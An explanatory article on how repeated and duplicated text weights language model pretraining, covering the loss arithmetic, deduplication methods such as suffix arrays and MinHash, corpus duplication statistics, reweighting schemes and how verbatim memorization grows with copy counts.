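# How duplicated and repeated text gains extra weight in language model training

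## How does repetition give a text extra weight in training?

A language model is a computer program that takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words and word fragments, and gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text called a corpus. Most of a typical corpus comes from the public web, which contains a lot of repetition. News sites reprint the same agency story, shops fill in the same template for thousands of products, and every copy of a free program carries the same licence. The model learns from each copy, so even if nobody decided to give a repeated text extra weight, it shapes the model more than a text that occurs once.

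During training, a language model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next at each position in a text. The loss, or training error, is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. It is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for a probability of 1/2, and 4.6 for a probability of 1/100. The gradient is the direction and size of the change to the model's parameters, its millions or billions of adjustable numbers, that would lower the loss on a given text. (Textbooks define the gradient with the opposite sign and then subtract it.) Training software computes the gradient for a whole batch of texts, moves the parameters a small step in that direction, and repeats this with the next batch.

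An epoch is one full pass over a dataset. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives the whole training recipe for the open model of the same name. The plan was a single pretraining epoch of 5.93 trillion tokens, and the version with 7 billion parameters took about 4 million tokens per batch, which comes to roughly 1.5 million steps. In a single epoch, the model sees each entry in the dataset once, so it sees a story with 90 entries 90 times.

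Researchers sort repeated text by how closely the copies match:

- An exact duplicate is a document or passage that occurs more than once with identical tokens.
- A near-duplicate differs from another text only in small edits or filled-in fields. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found flight advertisements that matched except for the cities, the months and the number of weekly flights, and a news story that opened with "MINEOLA, N.Y." in one copy and "(AP)" in another.
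- A semantic duplicate has the same meaning in different words or in another language. A translation is the plainest case.

Boilerplate is standard text that many pages reproduce, such as licences, menus and legal notices. Deduplication means finding repeated text in a corpus and removing all but one copy. The repeat count of a document or passage is the number of times the model is trained on it. An exposure to a fact is one instance of training on a text that states it, in any wording, so a fact can have many exposures even if no sentence about it is repeated.

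Repetition might have several different effects on a model, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. The model might memorize a passage verbatim, so that it continues the passage word for word when given the beginning. It might recall a fact, so that it answers a question correctly, perhaps without being able to recite any sentence that stated the fact. It might also favour a claim, which means giving that claim more probability than a rival.

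### Copies as weights

Write ℓ(x; θ) for the loss on document x of a model with parameters θ, added up over the document's tokens. The loss on a corpus of N documents is then a plain sum:

L(θ) = ℓ(x₁; θ) + ℓ(x₂; θ) + … + ℓ(x_N; θ)

No term in this sum depends on where its document came from or on whether the same document has already appeared. If k of the N entries are copies of one document d, they contribute k identical terms, which can be collected:

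L(θ) = k · ℓ(d; θ) + the terms of all other documents

The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so at fixed parameters the k copies of d together contribute k times the gradient of one copy. Keeping one copy and multiplying its loss by k would give the same gradient.

When a document d appears k times among N training documents, its copies in practice land in different batches. A random batch of B documents contains Bk/N copies of d on average, so d's average contribution to each gradient step is still proportional to k. If the loss is averaged over all N documents, d's share of the total weight is k/N, and adding copies of d slightly shrinks every other document's share.

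Statistical software uses the same equivalence between repetition and weight. The glossary of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, describes giving data points whole-number weights as "like duplicating each data point as many times as the weight value". According to the glossary, the equivalence holds only on average when fitting involves chance. This qualification applies to language models because their training data is shuffled.

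Deduplication fits the same formula. In *SoftDedup*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2024) write the training objective as a weighted sum over documents. Ordinary deduplication gives a weight of 1 to the copy it keeps and 0 to the rest, so the total weight of a group of k copies falls from k to 1. Their method keeps every document but samples a document less often the more its word sequences resemble the rest of the corpus.

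For near-duplicates, the terms add up only in part. In the flight advertisements, the wording shared by all the pages gets nearly the full weight of k, while each pair of cities gets the weight of the few pages that name it. For semantic duplicates, how far the terms add up depends on the model as well as the text. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) found in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* that the gradients from a text and its translation line up more closely in more capable models.

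### Ninety reprints against ten reports

Suppose a news agency reports that an earthquake caused a dam to fail, and 90 sites reprint the story. Ten journalists look into the matter separately, and each writes an article that blames poor maintenance. Call the earthquake claim A and the maintenance claim B, and suppose that all 100 articles lead up to the cause in the same words, so that the model has no way of telling the contexts apart. If the model gives A the probability p and B the rest, its loss over the 100 articles is

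F(p) = −90 log p − 10 log(1 − p)

The slope of F is zero where 90/p = 10/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.9. The loss there is 32.5, against 69.3 for a model that splits its probability evenly. In general, the expected loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of an online textbook, illustrates this with a blurry photo that is 60% likely to show a shirt and 40% likely to show a T-shirt, for which the best predictions are 0.6 and 0.4.

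A has one source and B has ten, so a predictor that gave every source equal weight would give A a probability of 1/11, or about 0.09. Its loss on the 100 articles would be 216.8, more than six times the minimum, so training would push it away from that answer. A user who always takes the model's most likely answer gets A every time, which is worse than getting it with probability 0.9.

The number of copies of a text measures how widely it circulated, not how many times someone investigated the events it describes. *Arabic Financial NLP* (2026) makes the same distinction for corpus research. If ten news articles repeat a company's explanation unchanged, a count of ten is right for studying circulation but misleading as a count of independent explanations. The agency may have been right about the dam and the ten journalists wrong, but ten separate inquiries provide independent evidence that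 89 reprints do not. The training loss does not distinguish between the two.

Ninety outlets is a large but plausible number for one story. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of them. Most of the 12,243 groups of copies were small, with 7,550 spanning two outlets and 165 spanning between 11 and 50. The sample held only about 28% of the collection it came from, so the real groups were larger. Of the 150 matched pairs that the researchers labelled, 52 came from agency stories, 40 from newspapers that shared an owner, 22 from other syndication and 8 from press releases. Another 27 were false matches that shared only boilerplate.

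The weak point of the example is its assumption about contexts. Reprints of one story also share their earlier paragraphs, so a model can learn to put nearly all its probability on A after those paragraphs and nearly all of it on B after the others. The loss is then close to zero on both groups, and the two claims no longer conflict in training. The training loss does not determine how such a model answers a plain question worded differently from all 100 articles; only experiments on conflicting claims can show that. So 0.9 is best read as the answer of a predictor that can use only frequency.

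Deduplicating this small corpus would reverse which answer is more likely. It would leave one copy of the agency story against ten articles, and the loss-minimizing probability of A would drop from 0.9 to 0.09.

### Why k copies do not have k times the effect

The derivation holds the parameters fixed, but training updates them after every batch. When the model trains on a second copy of a text in a later batch, it has already learned something from the first.

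The size of this effect depends on the last step of the model's computation, which gives each candidate token a score and turns the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. The gradient of the loss on each score is the predicted probability minus the target, where the target is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all others. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an example with three candidates at probabilities 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. The second is correct, so the gradient is 0.21, −0.31 and 0.10. Training moves the scores in the opposite direction to the gradient, so the correct score rises by an amount proportional to 0.31, which is 1 minus the probability the token already had. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, apply the same expression to language models and call it the token force. The force is strong when the model gives the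 next token a low probability and almost zero when that probability is already close to 1.

A toy case shows how quickly the effect of each copy shrinks. The model starts by giving the right token a probability p of 0.01, and a single score, the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), determines p. Each copy raises the score by 1 − p, so the increase gets smaller as p grows.

| Copy | Probability before | Push on the score | Probability after | Fall in loss |
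|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.990 | 0.026 | 0.973 |
| 2 | 0.026 | 0.974 | 0.067 | 0.931 |
| 5 | 0.299 | 0.701 | 0.462 | 0.436 |
| 10 | 0.794 | 0.206 | 0.826 | 0.039 |
| 20 | 0.930 | 0.070 | 0.934 | 0.005 |

Twenty copies raise the score by about 7.2 in total. If each copy had raised it as much as the first, the total would have been 19.8, so the twenty copies have about the same effect as seven copies at the first copy's strength. The probability rises fastest around the fifth copy, because a given change in the odds moves a probability most when it is near one half. A real model takes much smaller steps and shares its parameters among all the texts it learns, so only the pattern in this example applies to it.

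The result for the dam still holds. At p = 0.9, each of the 90 reprints pushes A up by only 0.1, while each of the ten articles pushes it down by 0.9, so the two totals are equal at 9. Each late copy has little effect alone, but together the copies keep the rarer articles from lowering the probability.

A copy's effect on the model also depends on the step size when it appears in training. *Olmo 3* gives a schedule for its 7-billion-parameter version in which the step size rises over the first 2,000 steps, then falls to a tenth of its peak by the end of pretraining. Other things equal, a copy in the last batches moves the parameters a tenth as far as it would have at the peak.

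Between copies of a text, the model trains on a lot of unrelated text, and many slightly conflicting updates gradually weaken what it had learned. Ren and colleagues call this process erosion. Retention is the share of the gain from an exposure that remains after such further training. Texts also compete for a limited number of parameters. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text and found that below a critical share of the mixture, a model memorized almost none of them, even when each one appeared hundreds of times. The threshold frequency for a fact is the share of the corpus below which a model of a given size does not learn that fact.

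A text that appears k times in the training data has weight k in the sum that training tries to minimize. The size of the effect on the model has to be measured.

### Weights that developers choose and weights that nobody chose

Developers also repeat text on purpose. They commonly upsample a chosen source, which means showing it to the model more often than it occurs in the corpus. The Olmo 3 team first cut its web collection from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion by removing repeated text, then deliberately repeated some of what remained. In one example schedule from *Olmo 3*, the developers drop the 40% of documents with the lowest quality scores and show the top 5% seven times.

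Others base the weight on the natural number of copies but compress the range. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on another open model, gives web documents a weight of 3 if they have 2 to 5 duplicates, 5 if they have up to 100, 8 if they have up to 1,000 and 10 if they have more. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a multilingual web corpus, calls the practice rehydration and sets the weights by how many of the documents at each level of duplication survived the quality filters.

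Keeping some trace of the duplicate count makes sense because people tend to copy what they find useful. *Olmo 3* treats a high number of duplicates as a weak sign of quality, and Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *xGen-small Technical Report*, say that their own tests agree, though they grant that published evidence is limited. This seems a fair reason to keep a well-liked tutorial at a weight of 3 or 5. But frequent copying doesn't show that a page's claims are true, and "quality" in these reports mostly means that models trained on the text do better on benchmarks.

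Most repetition happens without anyone deciding that the text deserves more weight. A crawler visits the same site several times, a mirror site republishes a whole archive, or a newspaper group runs one article in forty newspapers. Lee and colleagues point out that bot replies, automatic templates and licences recur for structural reasons, such as legal or economic ones, that are unrelated to their value as training text. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), an audit of large corpora, found the notice "In order to login you must be registered" 1.8 million times in OSCAR, a corpus of web pages. No developer would have chosen to give that sentence so much weight. The same audit found 139 million documents with exact duplicates in The Pile, but its makers had deliberately repeated some sources, so a high count alone doesn't show whether anyone intended the repetition. Popular claims are also repeated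 when thousands of people state the same belief in their own words, without copying each other.

Training software does not record the extra weight that a text gains from unplanned duplication. It processes each copy as an ordinary document with a weight of 1 and never computes the total, which is the k in the derivation above. A deliberate upsampling factor of 7, by contrast, is written in a configuration file, where a colleague can read, question and change it. Nijkamp and colleagues describe how the hidden weighting persists even in cleaned corpora, because many teams stop deduplication partway and the remaining near-duplicates still upsample the documents that were common to begin with. They prefer to store the natural count beside each document and use it openly when they sample, rather than let it "covertly steer dataset composition". The pipeline in *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), for a corpus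 of European Portuguese, also stores a weight with each document. This weight is based on the size of the document's group of duplicates and is capped for very large groups, which are usually spam or boilerplate.

These records cover only the copies that software can find. Metales and colleagues made edited reprints of 200 news articles by cutting the agency credit, the first line and the last 30% of the text, and their detector matched 92% of the reprints to the originals. They also had three language models reword the same articles while keeping every fact, name and number, and the detector matched none of these versions. Each reworded version would enter a corpus as a new document with a duplicate count of one.

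## How much repeated text do training corpora contain, and what does removing it change?

In 2021, Lee and colleagues measured the repeated text in four English corpora, removed it, and trained models on what remained. Their study established deduplication as standard practice, according to *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), a paper on multilingual corpora. Two of the corpora, C4 with 360 million web pages and RealNews with 31 million news pages, came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots taken since 2007. The other two were LM1B, with 30 million single sentences of news commentary, and the English part of Wiki-40B, with 2.9 million Wikipedia articles.

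The researchers counted the documents that nearly matched another document in the same corpus. They also counted the tokens in passages of at least 50 tokens that appeared word for word elsewhere.

| Corpus | Near-duplicate documents | Tokens in repeated 50-token passages |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 3.04% | 7.18% |
| RealNews | 13.63% | 19.4% |
| LM1B | 4.86% | 0.76% |
| Wiki-40B | 0.39% | 2.76% |

LM1B's low figure in the last column comes from its format: 90% of its documents are shorter than 50 tokens.

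These figures are for text that remained after earlier cleaning. The makers of C4 had removed paragraphs with the same hash, a number computed from a text that is always the same for identical texts. The makers of RealNews had dropped any article whose first 100 characters matched those of another. Such checks miss paragraphs that differ only in a city name, or stories that differ only in the agency credit at the top.

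Most groups of near-duplicate pages in C4, about 1.8 million, were pairs. But 280 groups had more than 5,000 pages each, and the largest had 250,933. One 61-word text about wedding designs ("believe me, brilliant ideas would be perfect") occurred 61,036 times, or on about one page in 6,000.

Much of the repeated text in C4 came from templates. One site had a separate page for each restaurant, offering parking nearby, and another had a page for each combination of hospital and procedure, with a prompt to compare prices. A notice on wallpaper-download pages occurred 40,340 times. In the two news corpora, the same article often appeared on several sites with slightly different formatting. RealNews included 73,403 pages from product-reviews.net, and 92% of them were near-duplicates. The few duplicates in Wikipedia were mostly automatically generated pages, such as the results of sports games.

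### Finding identical passages with a suffix array

Comparing every page in C4 with every other would take about 65 million billion comparisons. Lee and colleagues avoided this by sorting. They joined all the documents into one long sequence and considered its suffixes, where a suffix is everything from a given position to the end. The word "banana" has six suffixes, one for each starting letter. In alphabetical order they are:

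| Suffix | Starting position | Letters shared with the start of the suffix above |
|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | – |
| ana | 4 | 1 |
| anana | 2 | 3 |
| banana | 1 | 0 |
| na | 5 | 0 |
| nana | 3 | 2 |

The suffix array for "banana" lists the starting positions of its suffixes in alphabetical order: 6, 4, 2, 1, 5, 3. If a passage occurs twice, two suffixes begin with it, and sorting brings suffixes with the same beginning together. A program can therefore find every repeated passage in a single pass through the list by comparing each suffix with the next one. In "banana", the longest match is "ana", which starts at positions 4 and 2.

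In a corpus, the program finds neighbours in the array that share at least 50 tokens and removes the shared passage from one of the documents. Lee and colleagues chose 50 to be cautious. Matches of fewer than 10 tokens are common in ordinary language, and the researchers found no false positives when they read through matches of 25 tokens, so they doubled that length. The array stores only positions, but it took up 1.5 terabytes for the 350 gigabytes of C4. One large machine built it in under 12 hours.

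The method requires every token to match, so a template that inserts a new product name every 30 words never produces a shared run of 50 tokens, however many pages use it.

### Finding near-duplicates with MinHash

MinHash, which Andrei Broder published in 1997, estimates how much two documents overlap without comparing them directly. The program first lists each document's 5-grams, which are its runs of five consecutive words. The Jaccard similarity of two documents with 5-gram sets A and B is the number of 5-grams they share divided by the number that occur in either:

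J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

This measure falls quickly when words change, because changing one word alters up to five 5-grams. A 500-word page has 496 5-grams. If 11 widely spaced words change, the two versions share 441 of the 551 distinct 5-grams they contain between them, for a similarity of 0.80. Changing 25 words, or 5% of the page, lowers the similarity to 0.60.

Next, the program uses a hash function to assign each 5-gram what is in effect a random number, and keeps only the smallest number for each document. Two documents have the same smallest number when they share the 5-gram that produced it. Every 5-gram in their combined set is equally likely to have the smallest number, so the probability of a match equals the Jaccard similarity, s.

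One such comparison says little, so Lee and colleagues used 9,000 hash functions and arranged the results in r = 450 groups of b = 20. Two documents are a potential match if all 20 numbers agree in at least one group. The probability follows in a few steps:

- All 20 numbers in a given group agree with probability s^b.
- At least one number in that group differs with probability 1 − s^b.
- Every one of the 450 groups contains a difference with probability (1 − s^b)^r.
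- The documents are therefore a potential match with probability 1 − (1 − s^b)^r.

At s = 0.8, s^b is 0.0115 and the match probability is 99.5%. At s = 0.6, s^b is 0.000037 and the match probability is 1.6%. Raising s to the 20th power greatly magnifies a modest difference in similarity, and the 450 groups give similar pairs many chances to match. The program doesn't have to compare every pair, because documents that agree on a whole group end up in the same bin.

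Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used 14 groups of 8 to save computing time and storage. This makes the cutoff less sharp:

| Jaccard similarity | Match probability, 450 groups of 20 | Match probability, 14 groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04% | 5% |
| 0.6 | 1.6% | 21% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 56% |
| 0.8 | 99.5% | 92% |
| 0.9 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Lee and colleagues checked each potential match by computing the actual Jaccard similarity and the edit similarity. To get the edit similarity, they divided the number of token changes needed to turn one document into the other by the length of the longer document, then subtracted the result from 1. They linked pairs that scored above 0.8 on both measures into groups and kept one document from each group. A group can contain two documents that don't resemble each other if both resemble a third.

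The two methods find much of the same material. Of the pages that MinHash removed from C4, 77% also contained a repeated 50-token passage.

### What changed when Lee and colleagues retrained the models

The researchers trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters, similar in design to OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019. One learned from the original C4, one from C4 without near-duplicate pages, and one from C4 without repeated passages. Each run lasted about two epochs. They then had each model generate 100,000 texts, and counted a token as copied if it was part of a 50-token run that also occurred in the training data. They repeated the test with prompts made of the first 32 tokens of training pages. After one epoch, the shares of copied tokens were:

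| Training data | No prompt | Prompt from a duplicated page | Prompt from a unique page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.93% | 35.88% | 0.42% |
| Without near-duplicate pages | 0.19% | 3.34% | 0.42% |
| Without repeated passages | 0.14% | 5.71% | 0.22% |

Both kinds of deduplication cut unprompted copying by a factor of ten or more. Removing near-duplicate pages did not change how much the model copied unique pages, which suggests that the drop came from removing the copies rather than from a general change in the model. Most of what the original model copied without a prompt was advertising. Models trained on deduplicated data still copied some text, and they copied pages that had duplicates in the original data more than unique ones.

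The researchers also measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. On validation pages (pages held back from training to test the model) that had no copies anywhere in C4, all three models did about equally well. On validation pages with copies in the training data, the models trained on deduplicated text did worse, as expected, because they had seen less of that text in training. On Wikipedia text, removing repeated passages lowered perplexity by almost 3 points. Runs of a smaller model that differed only in their random starting point varied by about 1 point. The researchers trained only one large model on each version of the data, so the safer conclusion is that deduplication did not make the models worse, rather than that it improved them.

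Overlap between training and test data was also common. In C4, 4.6% of validation pages had a near-duplicate in the training set, and in RealNews 14.4% did. This overlap inflates the scores of models that memorize. Transformer-XL, an earlier model trained on LM1B, had a perplexity of 10.1 on test sentences with near-duplicates in its training data and 23.6 on the rest. A developer who picks the model with the best validation score may therefore be picking the one that best reproduces its training text. When Lee and colleagues found copies in both the training and test sets, they removed the training copy and kept the test copy.

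Their experiments were limited to models that were small by current standards and trained only on English, and did not test question answering or reasoning. The researchers noted that some tasks, such as answering factual questions without looking anything up, depend on memory, and that they had not checked whether removing repeated text harmed performance on them. They also pointed out that credits and attributions tend to recur across documents, so removing repeated passages could delete the name of a text's source while leaving the text in place.

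### Why newer corpora contain far more copies

C4 came from a single Common Crawl snapshot made in 2019. Newer corpora combine around a hundred snapshots. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that snapshots overlap heavily because the crawler revisited pages that had not changed.

The share of repeated text rises accordingly. The *Olmo 3* team started with 104 crawls, and after basic filtering, 67% of the documents were exact duplicates. After the team removed those, 23% of the remaining documents were near-duplicates. Removing both kinds of duplicates, and later repeated passages, eliminated three quarters of the documents. By contrast, when the same team ran MinHash on 160 million academic PDFs it collected itself, only 2.3% were near-duplicates. SlimPajama, a cleaned version of the RedPajama corpus, lost 49% of its content to MinHash, according to *Mix, MinHash, and Match*.

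No single figure describes how repetitive the web is. The 3% for C4 describes one crawl after some cleaning, while the 75% for Olmo 3 describes a decade of crawls before any deduplication. Much of the difference comes from crawlers collecting the same page at the same address repeatedly, so the number of copies depends partly on how long a page stayed online and how often the crawler came back.

### Is one copy the right number?

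When Penedo and colleagues built FineWeb, a corpus made from 96 crawls, they found that deduplicating across all the crawls barely raised models' benchmark scores. They had expected more deduplication to be better, as the results from 2021 suggested. They started with the newest crawl and worked backwards, removing from each older crawl everything that matched a page they had already kept. This cut about 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion. Models with 1.71 billion parameters, trained on 350 billion tokens of the result, scored far lower than models trained on RefinedWeb, an earlier web corpus.

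To find out why, they looked at one of the oldest crawls, from 2013. The procedure had removed about 90% of it and kept 31 billion tokens. They trained one model on the kept text and another on the removed text, which they first deduplicated separately. The model trained on the removed text did better. The kept text contained more advertisements, incoherent lists of keywords and badly formatted pages than the removed text.

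Deduplication can increase the share of junk in a corpus. Suppose a corpus of 100 documents has 10 junk pages that occur once each and 10 good pages with 9 copies each. Junk makes up 10% of the corpus, but if deduplication leaves one copy of each page, it makes up half. A page that people keep online for years appears in many crawls, while automatically generated gibberish may never appear in the same form twice. The effect was extreme in the 2013 crawl because all the pages that were still online later had already been counted in newer crawls.

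Penedo and colleagues then deduplicated each crawl separately, so a page could remain once per crawl, or up to 96 times. This left 20 trillion tokens, and models trained on a sample of them matched models trained on RefinedWeb. The researchers also tried milder ways of removing copies across crawls, such as keeping one document per web address or one occurrence of each line. Each removed between 71.5% and 85% of the tokens and made the models worse. They hypothesize that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing copies from groups of hundreds of thousands of documents, and that doing so in groups of fewer than about 100 can do harm.

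This experiment is better evidence about which pages a model should learn from than about how often it should see them. The models trained on 350 billion tokens out of 20 trillion, or 1.75%. A page with a copy in every crawl would appear in such a sample 1.7 times on average, so its many copies mainly made it more likely to be included at all. Penedo and colleagues also simulated 100 identical crawls. Almost every document occurs once in a sample of 1 billion tokens, but most occur several times in a sample of 1 trillion. A short test run can therefore miss the effects that copies would have in a full one.

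In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) came closer to separating the two effects. They used different methods to select 138 billion tokens from DCLM-baseline, a filtered web corpus of 3.8 trillion tokens that still contains many duplicates. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each selection and tested it on 22 tasks and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores 25%.

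| How the documents were selected | Copies in the selection | Average on 22 tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole groups of duplicates kept or dropped together | Many | 34.1 | 25.1 |
| Deduplicated, then sampled at random | One each | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| Sampled at random with duplicates in place | Few | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| Only documents with at least 7 duplicates, one copy of each | One each | 45.8 | 40.0 |

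Keeping the copies together gave by far the worst model. Yet frequently copied documents were better training material than the rest. Keeping only those documents, with one copy of each, worked about as well as any other method in the table, even though it discarded over 96% of the documents. Fang and colleagues got slightly better results by ranking each document on both its duplicate count and a quality score, taking the worse of the two ranks, and keeping one copy of each top-ranked document. When they had only 280 billion tokens to choose from, and so fewer good documents, keeping more copies of the better documents worked better.

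### Putting some of the copies back

*FineWeb2*, the successor to FineWeb, covers more than 1,000 languages and deduplicates each one across all crawls. The paper tests the effect by training separate models for nine languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Swahili. Deduplication generally helped, but how much varied by language for no obvious reason. The dataset also records the size of each group of duplicates, which made the later rehydration step possible.

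The team set the weights with its own quality filters, which check things like repeated words, punctuation and line length. It measured the share of documents that the filters removed at each group size. The group size with the lowest removal rate gets a weight of 10, so the model sees each surviving copy ten times. Sizes with a removal rate above the overall average get a weight of 1, and the rest fall in between. For example, suppose the filters remove 60% of all documents but only 40% at the best group size. With linear interpolation, a group size with a 50% removal rate would get a weight of 5.5.

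For French and most other languages the team checked, the removal rate was high for pages that occurred once, lower for pages with a moderate number of copies, and high again for the most copied pages. TxT360, an earlier corpus, used weights that rise steadily with the number of duplicates, and K2-V2 used them too. *FineWeb2* argues against those weights because they favour the most duplicated documents, which were of lower quality in its own tests. Rehydration improved benchmark scores even in languages where deduplication alone had done little.

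SoftDedup, the reweighting method of He and colleagues, never identifies groups at all. It gives each document a score for "commonness", based on a simple statistical model that predicts each token from the three before it. If that model gives the tokens of document x the probabilities P₁ to P_N, the commonness is their geometric mean:

p(x) = (P₁ · P₂ · … · P_N)^(1/N)

The researchers sorted the documents by this score and divided them into 20 equal segments. They gave each segment k a sampling weight proportional to (1/p_k)^T, where p_k is the commonness at the segment's boundary and T sets how strongly the weights differ. In the main experiment, the rarest text had ten times the weight of the most common text.

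He et al. trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 40 billion tokens from RedPajama's web pages. The average accuracy on 12 tasks was 36.8% with no reweighting, 37.4% with SlimPajama's deduplicated version of the same pages, and 38.6% with SoftDedup. SlimPajama also differs from RedPajama in other cleaning steps, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of deduplication. Ordinary deduplication did better than SoftDedup on the factual question sets TriviaQA and WebQuestions. On corpora that others had already deduplicated, models trained with SoftDedup reached the same perplexity in 26% to 39% fewer steps. But an original page full of everyday phrases also scores high on commonness, so SoftDedup would show it less often.

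### Deduplication as a new set of weights

All of these procedures determine how much weight each text gets. Removing every copy but one gives equal weight to a page that 10,000 sites reproduced and a page that nobody read. Deduplicating each crawl separately gives a page more weight the longer it stayed online. Nijkamp and colleagues observe that the usual methods, whether they stop deduplicating partway or restore some copies afterwards, all produce weights that rise much more slowly than the raw number of copies, often roughly with its logarithm.

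The choice matters a lot in the earlier dam example, where 90 reprints of one story blame an earthquake and ten separate articles blame poor maintenance. We assume here that the software groups all 90 reprints together and identifies none of the ten articles as copies.

| Rule | Weight of the agency story | Weight of the ten articles | Story's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every copy | 90 | 10 | 90% |
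| Keep one copy | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| TxT360 weights | 5 | 10 | 33% |
| *FineWeb2*, if groups of 90 pass the filters best | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| *Olmo 3* example, if only the story is in the top 5% for quality | 7 | 10 | 41% |
| *Olmo 3* example, if only the articles are in the top 5% | 1 | 70 | 1% |

None of these rules takes into account how many people investigated the dam. Keeping one copy of each text comes closest, but only because the ten journalists happened to write ten different texts. Ten differently worded articles paid for by one company would get the same weight. The researchers compared their methods on benchmarks, perplexity and copying, but did not test which of two conflicting claims a model became more likely to state. A rule that improves the average benchmark score could make a model either more or less likely to state a disputed claim.

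*Mix, MinHash, and Match* proposes a different use for duplicates. It treats a page's presence in several independently built datasets as a sign of quality, because the page has passed several filters. This is more informative than a raw count of copies on the web, but neither measure shows whether the text is true.

Developers now tend to remove as many copies as they can and then repeat text on purpose, as the *Olmo 3* team did. Besides the link between duplicate counts and quality, the team's report gives two reasons: deduplication makes training more efficient, and the benefit of repeating a document shrinks rapidly after a handful of times. The team accepted that aggressive deduplication would discard the duplicate counts, and used a quality classifier to decide what to repeat. The classifier scores web pages by how much they resemble a set of examples that includes user conversations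 with chatbots and explanations from an online forum.

The resulting weights vary widely. The cleaned web collection had 9.67 billion documents, and the final training mix included at most 3.15 billion of them, so at least two thirds had a weight of zero. The collection of mathematical web pages had 34 billion tokens but supplied 152 billion to the mix, or about four and a half passes. The mix also included about three passes over program code, but only about two thirds of a pass over Wikipedia and Wikibooks. The team chose the proportions of sources and topics by training many small models on different mixtures and predicting which mixture would do best on its benchmarks.

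Other developers leave the decision to whoever uses the corpus. *LLM360 K2* (2025), a report on an open 65-billion-parameter model, describes the crawled web as "naturally upsampled" for various reasons, only some of them related to quality. It recommends storing the number of duplicates with each document so that users can set the weights themselves.

### Boilerplate inside otherwise different pages

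Removing duplicate documents leaves most boilerplate in place. Suppose two unrelated 1,000-word articles each end with the same additional 100-word legal notice. Each document has 1,096 5-grams, and the two share 96 of the 2,096 distinct 5-grams between them. Their Jaccard similarity is therefore about 0.05, so MinHash will practically never match them. If a million different articles carry the notice, document-level deduplication keeps all million copies of it. MinHash does work when the boilerplate is the whole document. According to *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, it is very good at finding licences that differ only in the names, and filler text written to attract search engines.

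Developers can remove some boilerplate before they look for duplicates. Common Crawl offers a ready-made text version of each page, but Penedo and colleagues found that it kept too many menus and standard notices. They extracted the text from the original pages with a more selective program, and models trained on the result scored higher. Rules that target particular phrases remove much less text. Penedo and colleagues applied C4's rules against lines that mention JavaScript, cookie policies or terms of use to their own data, and each rule removed under 0.5% of the tokens.

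*Olmo 3* added a separate stage that used suffix arrays to find repeated passages. After exact and near-duplicate documents had been removed, this stage removed repeated passages of at least 500 bytes, or roughly 80 English words, along with short pieces of text caught between two such passages. It kept at least one occurrence of each repeated passage, which earlier suffix-array methods did not always do. The stage removed 14% of the remaining text but only about 1% of the documents, which suggests that a lot of boilerplate had survived inside pages that were otherwise different.

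Even this leaves a good deal of repeated text in the corpus. A one-line copyright notice or a list of menu items is usually far shorter than the 500-byte threshold. The corpus was also too large to process in one piece, so the team divided it into 57 parts for this stage and 32 for the near-duplicate stage. A long notice that occurs in all 57 parts therefore keeps at least 57 copies, and a news story can keep one near-identical version in each of the 32, though these numbers are small compared with the original counts.

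*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) reports that well-known deduplicated corpora still contain near-duplicate documents, paraphrased templates, and pages with the same content in different words.

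## How does word-for-word memorization grow with the number of copies?

Researchers usually test for verbatim memorization by prompting a model with the beginning of a passage from its training data and checking whether it continues the passage exactly. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a string s as extractable with k tokens of context if s directly follows a k-token string p in the training data and the model outputs s when prompted with p. The model must use greedy decoding, which always picks the token with the highest probability. For example, if the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable.

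Researchers can also let a model write freely and search its output for passages from the corpus. To copy a passage this way, the model has to begin it by chance and then continue it correctly. Each doubling of the number of copies multiplies the rate of this unprompted copying, whereas it adds a roughly constant number of percentage points to the share of passages that pass the extraction test.

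### When the model gets the beginning of a passage

Carlini and colleagues tested GPT-Neo, a family of four open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, on passages from its training data, an 825-gigabyte corpus called The Pile. Because a random sample would have contained hardly any heavily copied text, they drew 1,000 passages from each of many narrow ranges of copy counts, such as 6 to 8 or 724 to 861. They did this for passage lengths from 50 to 500 tokens, which gave about 500,000 passages in total. The models had to produce the last 50 tokens of each passage, or about 25 words, from the tokens before them.

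The share of extractable passages rose with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 10 copies to 20 added about as much as going from 100 to 200. Models did recite passages with only a few copies, but rarely. Given 150-token prompts, the 2.7-billion-parameter model recited 53.6% of the passages that occurred 100 times. Because each passage either passes the test or fails it, the gradual rise means that some passages need far more copies than others to become extractable.

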